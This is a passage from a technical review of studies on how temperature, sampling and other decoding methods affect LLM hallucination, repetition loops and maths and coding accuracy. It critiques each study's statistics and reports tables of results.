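
Li and colleagues conclude that sampling causes more hallucinations in professional domains such as biomedicine and science, while greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones such as education. The evidence for this is weak. They report no significance tests, and with 200 questions per domain, two rates need to differ by roughly 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. Llama's largest gaps, of about 10 points in biomedicine, finance and education, just exceed that threshold, but none of ChatGPT's do. In science, where they conclude that sampling does worse, greedy decoding differs from either sampling method by at most 1 point.

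Greedy decoding has the highest mean hallucination rate in the table for both models, which counts against the idea that it is the safest choice for facts. But top-p sampling with p = 0.5 is also cautious, and is identical to greedy decoding whenever one token has more than half the probability, so the comparison is mostly between different ways of favouring likely text. When Li and colleagues varied p from 0.2 to 1, hallucination rates went up and down in biomedicine and science and barely changed in the other domains.

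The choice of questions should also have made decoding matter more than usual, because the benchmark keeps only questions to which ChatGPT gave three dissimilar responses. A different random draw is most likely to change an answer's content on these questions.

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 methods on tasks that included mathematics and factual writing. The main models were Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions. FActScore, in the last column, is the percentage of individual facts in a response that are correct.

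| Method | GSM8K maths, base model | GSM8K maths, chat model | FActScore, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.9 | 24.8 | 44.7 |
| Beam search | 17.2 | 28.8 | 47.8 |
| Temperature sampling | 16.3 | 25.5 | 45.1 |
| Top-p | 13.0 | 24.3 | 44.8 |
| Top-k | 9.1 | 24.4 | 44.1 |

The three highest FActScores all came from deterministic methods, which give the same output every time. Shi and colleagues infer that deterministic methods tend to hallucinate less and that randomness may add false statements. But greedy decoding, the simplest deterministic method, scored slightly lower than temperature sampling and about 2 points lower than two less common sampling methods. The lowest score, 36.4, also came from a deterministic method, DoLa, which often failed to end its answers properly. The results are therefore better evidence for beam search than for deterministic methods in general.

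The comparison also disadvantages greedy decoding, because every other method used its best setting for each dataset, and greedy decoding has no settings to tune. The best temperatures were often as low as 0.1 or 0.2, so much of the "temperature sampling" in the table was close to greedy decoding. With one fixed setting for all tasks, temperature sampling's normalised score fell by about 12% on the base model and 4% on the chat model.

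The choice of method mattered much less for chat models and for large ones. On GSM8K, the standard deviation across the 14 methods was 23% of the mean for the 7B base model and 6% for the 7B chat model. For the 70B versions, it was 12% and 2%. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in confidence. The average entropy of next-token predictions on GSM8K was 1.05 for the 7B base model and 0.27 for its chat version. This may explain why later studies, which mostly test large, heavily instruction-trained models, find so little effect of temperature.

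Voting changes which temperature is best. With a vote over 20 samples per question, the 7B chat model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.0% at a temperature of 0.5 to 36.9% at 0.9. The best deterministic method reached 28.8%. A higher temperature could therefore help when voting even if an experiment that measures single answers finds no benefit from it.

### Errors that start with the first word

Temperature has little effect on an error that the model makes confidently at the start of its answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT gave its "Yes" or "No" before any working in 98% of its answers, and GPT-4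 did so in 96%.

When that first word was wrong, the models justified it with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but in a separate conversation it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues use the term snowballing for false claims that a model makes to stay consistent with an earlier mistake, even though it can identify them as false on their own.

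With greedy decoding, ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly. At temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, both models' rates of errors and snowballed hallucinations stayed similarly high. This would be expected if the wrong first word already had most of the probability. For example, if the wrong first word is "No" and it has a probability of 95% at temperature 1, it has about 96% at 0.9, 99% at 0.6 and 100% at 0, so the model would nearly always be wrong at all of these temperatures.

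Changing the prompt reduced errors far more than changing the temperature. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. The models could often work out the answer in several steps but not in a single word, and changing the temperature does not let them write out those steps.

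One weakness of the experiment is that every question within a set has the same correct answer. All the numbers in the first set are prime, for instance, so a model with a habit of answering "No" would do badly at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that beam search might help, because it could keep a different opening as a candidate until the false justification made the wrong one less likely. They couldn't test this because OpenAI's interface didn't offer beam search.

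### Newer models and harder questions

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature on long answers about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Each conversation has three turns, with follow-up questions written by another model. Outside coding, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looks for the source online, reads it, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines each contribute up to 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. Coding contributes 600 responses, each counted as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

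The temperature comparison covered GLM-4.7 in its thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.5, both without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Domain | GLM-4.7, T = 0 | GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | GLM-4.7, T = 1 | Opus 4.5, T = 0 | Opus 4.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 67.7 | 64.6 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| Research | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| Medicine | 90.9 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
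| Coding | 59.2 | 60.3 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Average | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 59.6 |

Fan and colleagues call temperature's influence negligible. They report no significance test, but the average hallucination rates differ by less than half a percentage point, and the larger differences within domains follow no consistent pattern. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal cases was lowest at the middle temperature. By comparison, web search cut the average rate for Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%.

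This is better evidence about hallucination than an exam score, because the models had many chances to invent things and often did. Fan and colleagues also exclude reasoning mistakes from their definition, so better arithmetic can't lower the rate. But in the three domains with citations, the rate is a share of the claims a model makes, so it would not show whether a lower temperature made a model decline more often or make fewer claims. The temperature comparison also leaves out a separate set of 350 short questions, on which models tended to abstain when the item they were asked about was fictitious and to give false answers when it was real but obscure.

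*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful statistical comparison. Its benchmark has 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which sources disagree, and models must answer from memory. For example, the reference answers for Mother Teresa's birth date are 26 and 27 August 1910. A response counts as complete recall if it gives every documented answer and nothing false, as partial recall if it gives only some of them, and as failed recall otherwise. Pan and colleagues ran four open models at temperatures of 0 and 1, with all other settings the same.

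| Model | Complete recall, T = 1 | Complete recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

The largest change in complete recall was 0.46 percentage points, or five questions out of 1,094. Because each model answered the same questions twice, Pan and colleagues used exact McNemar tests, which compare how many questions changed outcome in each direction. All the p-values were at least 0.53. The 1,094 questions cover 402 disagreements between sources, since several questions can be about the same disagreement. Pan and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated confidence intervals, and every interval for the change in complete recall included zero.

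There is no sign in the results that low temperature reduced complete recall. It might have been expected to, because lowering the temperature favours the better-known account of a fact, and complete recall also requires the less-known one. More reasoning made a much bigger difference. It raised complete recall by 12.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B, whose score changed by only 0.2 points with temperature.

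The evidence on false answers is less clear. At temperature 0, failed recall fell by up to 1.4 points in three of the four models and rose by 0.9 points in the fourth, Gemma. Pan and colleagues report significance tests only for complete recall. Failed recall also includes admissions of ignorance, which the prompt encouraged, and runs that produced no usable answer, so a model could replace false answers with "I don't know" without changing its failed-recall score.

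### False details in the question

Models can also hallucinate by accepting false details in a user's prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this with clinical prompts in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. According to a summary by the AI vendor Respan, they tested six models on 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented element, such as a fake laboratory test or a condition that doesn't exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

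Omar and colleagues found that changing the temperature did not significantly reduce hallucination. Fan and colleagues, who cite this result, specify that the temperature was set to 0. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, models hallucinated in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23% (both p < 0.001).

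The contrast makes sense because when a doctor's note mentions a test result, the most likely continuation discusses that result, whether or not the test exists. Lowering the temperature makes that continuation more likely, while a warning in the prompt can make a different one most likely. Genuine documents can also influence a model's output, and a 172-billion-token study has tested temperature with such documents in the prompt.

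A smaller experiment also found that prompts matter more than temperature. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In an analysis of variance, instructions had a significant effect on all three models' scores, and temperature had a comparatively minor one. But the scores are weak evidence about truth, because they measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer in wording or meaning, and a false answer can share most of its words with a true one. Word overlap was also low, averaging only 0.19 out of 1 even for the best prompting method.

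### Temperatures above 1

The null results hold only up to a temperature of about 1. When Renze and Guven raised GPT-3.5's temperature further, its accuracy on the small exam began to fall quickly and reached zero at around 1.6, where the text was incoherent. They tried this with only one model, so accuracy may collapse at a different temperature in others, but raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable in any model.

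High temperatures give too much probability to the enormous number of tokens that make no sense in context. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 100,000 bad tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally.

| Temperature | Chance of drawing a bad token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% |
| 1.6 | 50% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 removes a risk that was already small, but raising it to 1.6 ruins half the tokens. Truncation can prevent much of that damage.

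This asymmetry may partly explain why people believe that low temperatures prevent hallucination. Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.5 greatly improves the output, but mostly because the model stops producing incoherent text. Most of that text isn't hallucination in the usual sense, because it isn't plausible. A model that no longer produces it may still fluently invent facts, such as a person's birthday.

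### Whether users can set the temperature

The temperature setting isn't always available, and developers have changed its range and default between models. According to Renze and Guven, OpenAI's interface allowed values from 0 to 1 for GPT-3.5, with a default of 0.7, and values from 0 to 2 for GPT-4, with a default of 1. OpenAI gave no reason for the defaults or for the change.

By early 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that users couldn't configure the temperature of the GPT models in their study (versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2). They set most of the other models to 0, including Claude Opus 4.5, but left Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0, as Google strongly recommends. They quote Google's warning that a lower value "may lead to unexpected behavior, such as looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. In theory, sharpening should help most on these tasks.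 The quoted guidance comes without data, but it is a reason not to assume that temperature 0 is harmless for a model tuned to reason at 1.

Later in 2026, Pan and colleagues state that they used temperature 0 for all the models they accessed through an interface, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either OpenAI had brought the setting back or the request had no effect, and they don't say which. Their temperature comparison isn't affected because it used only open models. People who run an open model themselves can always choose the temperature, and developers often recommend high ones. Following those recommendations, Pan and colleagues used 1.0 for the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models in their main results and 0.6 for OLMo. For a closed model, the only safe course is to check the documentation for the exact version and then run the same prompt several times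 to see whether the setting has any effect.

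## Temperature and search experiments with source documents

The largest test of temperature on questions about supplied documents is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). JV Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. Roig ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting. All 35 answered questions about roughly 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also answered questions about 128,000 tokens, and 11 about 200,000.

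### Asking about things that don't exist

The experiments use documents generated with the method from Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025). A program fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The program does not use a language model, and the correct answer to every question comes from the database. Some questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require combining information from several documents, such as counting one landlord's leases.

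A third group of questions measures fabrication. Some ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, using an unused name from the same list. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct response is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. Any specific answer about a tenant who doesn't exist is an invention, because there is no lease to misread. If a model gives the wrong rent for a real lease, it may have misread the lease or looked at a different one.

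Questions also include format instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which might discourage some models from declining to answer. This could raise the fabrication rate, but it would do so at every temperature.

### How much temperature mattered

At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. The best and worst models differed by more than 70 points, from 97.4% for GLM 4.5 to 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B. The 2-point figure may overstate the effect of temperature, because the best and worst of four noisy scores will differ somewhat by chance.

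A few models were more sensitive. Accuracy varied by 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B, and Qwen 2.5 32B's score on questions that combine documents varied by 10.6 points. At 200,000 tokens, however, most models' overall accuracy varied by less than 2 points.

Roig also counted how often each metric was best at temperature 0, across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware.

| Metric | Best at T = 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1 |
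|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Accuracy on single-document questions | 42 | 48 |
| Accuracy on questions that combine documents | 51 | 39 |
| Fabrication rate | 42 | 48 |

### Do higher temperatures reduce fabrication?

From the last row, Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. But this compares temperature 0 with three higher settings together. If temperature had no effect, each setting would have the lowest fabrication rate by chance in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, so one of the higher temperatures would be best in about 67. In fact, one of them was best in 48. Temperature 0 was best in 47% of combinations, nearly twice as often as chance would predict.

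This does not establish that temperature 0 reduces fabrication, because a quarter is the right baseline only if the four results vary independently. If fabrication instead rose steadily with temperature in half of the combinations and fell steadily in the other half, temperature 0 would be best in 50% of them and worst in the rest, with no benefit on average. The observed 47% is close to that 50%. Greedy runs also tend to be nearly identical, so averaging eight of them removes less random variation than averaging eight varied samples, which makes temperature 0 more likely to come out either best or worst.

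The 90 combinations are not independent evidence either. They involve only 35 models, many from the same families. They also include at most 72 pairs of model and context length, so at least 18 combinations repeat a pair on different hardware.

The differences are also small. In Roig's results at 32,000 tokens, 28 of the 35 models had a fabrication rate at their most accurate setting that was less than 1 percentage point above their lowest rate at any setting. The largest difference was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, whose lowest rate was still 49.5%. By comparison, Qwen3 235B's rate at temperature 0 differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same type of hardware (24.0% and 21.6%).

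Roig's conclusion doesn't hold for every model. With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1. A direct comparison of those two temperatures for every model, with confidence intervals, would be more informative than a count of winners. The study gives no good reason to choose a low or a high temperature to prevent fabrication, which agrees with the null results from experiments without documents.

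### Smaller experiments with source text

Two other studies from 2026 also found little effect. One, *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how closely answers resembled reference answers and the supplied context. Most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Similarity is only a rough guide to truth, but a drop this large suggests that randomness harmed this older model's answers.

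*Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite personal documents. Without safeguards, an automatic checker found an average of 2.48 hallucinations per document at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviations were 3.84 and 3.63 and, judging by the totals, each setting had only 25 documents. With all the safeguards on, the average was instead lower at temperature 0 (0.12) than at temperature 1 (0.24).

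Low temperatures helped in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), in which a Llama model repeatedly translated 30 news articles between English and French. At a temperature close to 0, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, whereas at temperature 1 it kept falling. Each translation is the source for the next, so if sampling an unlikely word changes a detail, later rounds cannot recover it. The most likely translation of a clear sentence is also usually faithful, so this task favours low temperatures.

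### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless repetition. Roig counted a response as endlessly repeating if it reached the maximum length without finishing. Nearly all models avoided this with 32,000-token documents, but some failed often with longer ones. The table shows the percentage of responses that never finished.

| Model and context length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
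|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For eight of the ten models with significant problems, the rate of getting stuck fell with every increase in temperature. GLM 4.7 had the largest relative difference, getting stuck 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, but the absolute difference was only 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B got stuck about 7 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, a difference of 12 points.

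Repetition loops form because a model's output becomes part of its input. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next, and greedy decoding cannot escape the loop once the phrase is the most likely continuation. If a model gives 90% probability to repeating the phrase and 10% to moving on at the end of each repetition, the chance that it is still repeating 20 rounds later depends heavily on temperature.

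| Temperature | Chance of repeating again | Chance of repeating 20 more times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 99.6% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 95.8% | 43% |
| 1 | 90% | 12% |

If earlier repetitions have raised the probability of another repeat to 99.9%, the model has a 98% chance of repeating itself 20 more times, even at temperature 1. This may be why a high temperature didn't stop Qwen3 4B from repeating itself.

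*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) calls a position in a loop locked if the decoding method is certain to continue the loop there. Greedy decoding locks a position as soon as the repeated token is the most likely one. Truncation can also lock a position. In the 90% example, p-less sampling keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.82, the sum of the squared probabilities, so only the repeated token remains. Top-p with p = 0.9 does the same once the repeated token has more than 90% of the probability.

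Researchers disagree about why language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two main explanations: repetition in the training text and copying circuits that form in the network. The two are compatible because repeated training data can affect how those circuits develop.

Reducing loops need not reduce hallucination, because a loop is neither a correct answer nor an invented one. In Roig's 2025 study, loops were rare on fabrication questions and single-document questions, and occurred mostly when the model had to combine documents. With 200,000 tokens of documents, raising GLM-4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 cut runaway responses from 184 to 4, but accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) similarly finds that a higher temperature reduces looping by making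 a model explore more, but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause it to revisit the same paths.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model that is good at finding facts isn't necessarily good at recognising that a fact is missing. With 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally accurate on single-document questions, at 91.5% and 90.2%. When the information didn't exist, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama did so 49.5% of the time. (These are each model's best scores, which may come from different temperatures.)

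A model can have one of these abilities without the other. To answer a question about a real lease, it must find the lease and copy the right figure, but when the lease doesn't exist, it must detect that nothing matches and answer "Unknown" instead of giving a plausible figure. A model that always gave a figure could score 100% on questions about real leases and still fabricate an answer to every question about nonexistent ones. A test that includes only answerable questions can't detect this.

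Temperature may have had no consistent effect on fabrication because a model probably assigns a higher probability to "Unknown" on some questions and to an invented figure on others. Lowering the temperature would then reduce fabrication on the first group and increase it on the second, so the effects would partly cancel out.

Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training, because it varies more between model families than with size. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare training methods, and resistance also depends on how much text the model reads. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate was 7.0% with 32,000 tokens of documents and 69.5% with 200,000. The study used only English documents built from templates and tested only open models available around the end of 2025, so newer or closed models may behave differently.

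### Penalising uncertainty during search

Researchers were trying to reduce hallucination by avoiding uncertain text before chatbots became popular. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) tested this approach on image captions and on sentences written from Wikipedia tables. The sources were images and tables instead of documents, but the aim was still to stop a model from adding things that the source doesn't support.

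A positive correlation between uncertainty and hallucination motivated the work. It was weak across all the captions, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.36 depending on the model and the type of uncertainty, but the difference between the most and least certain predictions was large. Xiao and Wang grouped the verbs in captions by the entropy of the model's prediction. For a transformer model, 3% of the verbs were wrong in the lowest-entropy group, compared with 44% in the highest. For the table descriptions, human judges rated 99% of the model's most certain sentences as faithful to the table, but only 41% of its least certain ones.

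Xiao and Wang then changed beam search to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the usual log-probability:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y$ is the partial text, $u$ is its accumulated uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They ran five separately trained copies of each model to split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the copies' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement between the copies, and is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the aleatoric part. For example, uncertainty is all aleatoric if every copy gives the same three words equal probability, and nearly all epistemic if each copy is almost sure of a different word.

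| Captions from one model | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic penalty, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric penalty, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

Both penalties reduced hallucination, but largely by making the model mention fewer objects. If the hallucination percentages refer to objects mentioned, the epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 real ones. The aleatoric penalty often produced captions such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for", which are predictable and useless.

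The table descriptions improved less. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 10 to 20, the share of faithful sentences went from 79% to 84%, then to 80%, while the share of fluent ones fell from 92% to 83% to 73%. With 100 sentences per setting, a 5-point gain could easily be chance. Uncertain statements were much more likely to be false, but penalising uncertainty did not give the model true statements to use instead. It also penalised true statements with high uncertainty.

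### Using uncertainty to decide when to intervene

*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) uses entropy differently. Its premise is that a summarisation model that doesn't know how to continue falls back on words that are common in general, whether or not the document supports them. When entropy is high, the method therefore penalises words that would be likely even without the document:

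$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\}\,\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\}$ is 1 if the entropy is at or above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The last probability comes from a separate language model that doesn't take the document as input.

Suppose a summary has reached "jailed for". The model gives "four" a probability of 0.3 with or without the document, and gives "eighteen" 0.2 with it and 0.02 without it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and entropy above the threshold, "four" scores −0.60 and "eighteen" scores 0.35, so "eighteen", the word that the document made more likely, ranks higher. But the adjustment can also raise a very unlikely word above "four". A word with a probability of 0.001 given the document and 0.000001 without it scores 0. This is a reason to apply the adjustment only when the model is uncertain.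 In the paper's tests, applying it at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, by 3.1%, compared with 1.0% for the version with a threshold.

Van der Poel and colleagues tested the method on short summaries of BBC articles. Entropy was higher at the first word of a hallucination than at supported words, averaging 3.1 versus 2.4 in one of their two models. But the evidence that the method improves summaries is weak. One automatic factuality score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the first model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for the second, while another score fell for both. The researchers trust the first score more because it was trained on this type of summary. They did not have people evaluate the new summaries, and one printed example got worse. The article was about a driver who killed a motorcyclist, but the new summary described a crash that "killed a couple".

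Later work mostly adds evidence from the source instead of just preferring likelier text. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) builds directly on the 2022 method. *CoCoLex* (2025), designed for legal text, gives more weight to copying from the source as entropy rises. *PrefixNLI* (2025) trains a checker to estimate whether the source supports the summary so far, then uses that estimate instead of entropy to adjust the score of each possible next token. *HaloProbe* (2026) similarly guides a beam search for image captions with a trained hallucination detector.

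These methods don't always transfer to other tasks. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, found that decoding methods like that of van der Poel and colleagues struggled to improve on ordinary fine-tuning when models had to describe specialised data. Duong and colleagues instead trained the models further.

*Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) departs further from sharpening. When a model reasoning about images has high entropy over its next token, the method feeds it a blend of possible tokens, weighted by probability. It returns to single tokens when entropy falls.

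*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether entropy is a good guide to when to intervene. The method adds a correction to the model's internal state while it writes a caption, which pushes it towards what the image shows. Applying the correction by a fixed rule reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 53% to 32%. Applying it more readily after high-entropy steps reduced the share to 29%. Some of that extra benefit came from intervening more often, since a fixed rule with the same number of interventions reached 30.5%. Entropy-based timing accounted for only about 1.5 points of the 24-point reduction.

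The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell much less, from 15.3% to 13.6%. The corrected captions may therefore also have mentioned fewer objects, as in Xiao and Wang's experiment. The method uses the entropy at the previous token, so it can't adjust the first token or prevent a model from starting its answer with a wrong "Yes" or "No".

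## Experiments with sharpening of whole answers and reasoning steps

Changing the temperature has little effect on how often a model invents facts, but sharpening can raise scores in mathematics and programming by tens of percentage points. The largest gains are mostly in base models, and models that developers have already tuned usually gain much less. Gains on hard science questions are smaller and less consistent.

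### Power sampling, low temperature and reinforcement learning

Karan and Du tested their Metropolis–Hastings sampler, with an exponent of 4, on three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They compared it with plain sampling, sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO generates several solutions to each training problem and rewards those that score better than the rest of the group. It changes the model's weights, so it isn't a decoding method, but several researchers have argued that it works mostly by sharpening.

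MATH500 is the 500-problem version of MATH, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming tasks with automatic checks. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-turbo compares the tested model's responses to 805 general requests with its own, and the score is the percentage of the tested model's responses judged better, adjusted for length.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
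|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
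| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat plain sampling in all 12 comparisons and low-temperature sampling in 11. On MATH500, though, low temperature alone gave most of the gain: 19.4 of 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 13.0 of 20.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.8 of 10.8 for Phi. Lowering the temperature requires no extra tokens, whereas power sampling generates about nine times as many. Much of that extra generation also adds little accuracy. On the Qwen models, two revisions per block raised MATH500 accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none, and going from two revisions to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points.

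For both Qwen models, GRPO did better than power sampling on MATH500 and worse on HumanEval. Its advantage on MATH500 is unsurprising because the GRPO training used MATH problems. The largest gap between the methods was 59.8 points in power sampling's favor, for Phi on HumanEval. This gap is a poor measure of power sampling's strength because GRPO had lowered Phi's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so something had probably gone wrong in the training.

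The GPQA results also need caution. Guessing gets 25% right, so all three models started close to chance. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise of 11 points is probably real, but Qwen2.5-7B's rise of 4 could easily be luck. The two Qwen models also have the same plain-sampling score as each other on HumanEval and again on GPQA, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

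Karan and Du think the AlpacaEval results suggest that the benefit extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. It may, but a judge can prefer a fluent false response, so its preferences don't measure truth.

### Lower-entropy tokens and more confident steps

EM-INF adjusts the logits to lower the entropy of each token choice. Agarwal and colleagues report that on SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, it let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or exceed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was also three times as efficient as self-consistency or repeated refinement of one answer. The other three models date from 2024, and comparing different models does not separate the effect of EM-INF from the strength of the Qwen model. Agarwal and colleagues present EM-INF as a way to draw out abilities a model already has from pretraining, so there is little reason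 to expect it to help where those abilities are missing.

Legrand and colleagues tested step selection by self-certainty on five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On MATH500, choosing the most self-certain of two, four or eight candidate steps matched or beat a single greedy pass, and in several cases it also matched or beat self-consistency with the same number of samples. They also tested the models on 100 GSM8K problems in English and in Danish. The models did much worse in Danish, but step selection still helped, sometimes raising accuracy to as much as four times that of the greedy pass.

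Parts of this comparison favour step selection. The greedy pass had a limit of 1,500 tokens, while step selection could run for 40 steps of up to 300 tokens each, or 12,000 in total, and stopped only once it had an answer in a valid format. Self-consistency with two samples is also a very weak baseline, because its expected accuracy is the same as that of a single sample. If the two samples agree, the vote returns their shared answer, and if they disagree, a random tie-break picks one of them.

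With Qwen2.5-3B, 100 MATH500 problems and 16 candidates per step, accuracy peaked when selection covered only the first one to five steps and was lower when it covered every step. Legrand and colleagues suspect that constantly selecting for confidence leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning. They also found that correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the earliest steps, so most of the useful information may come early.

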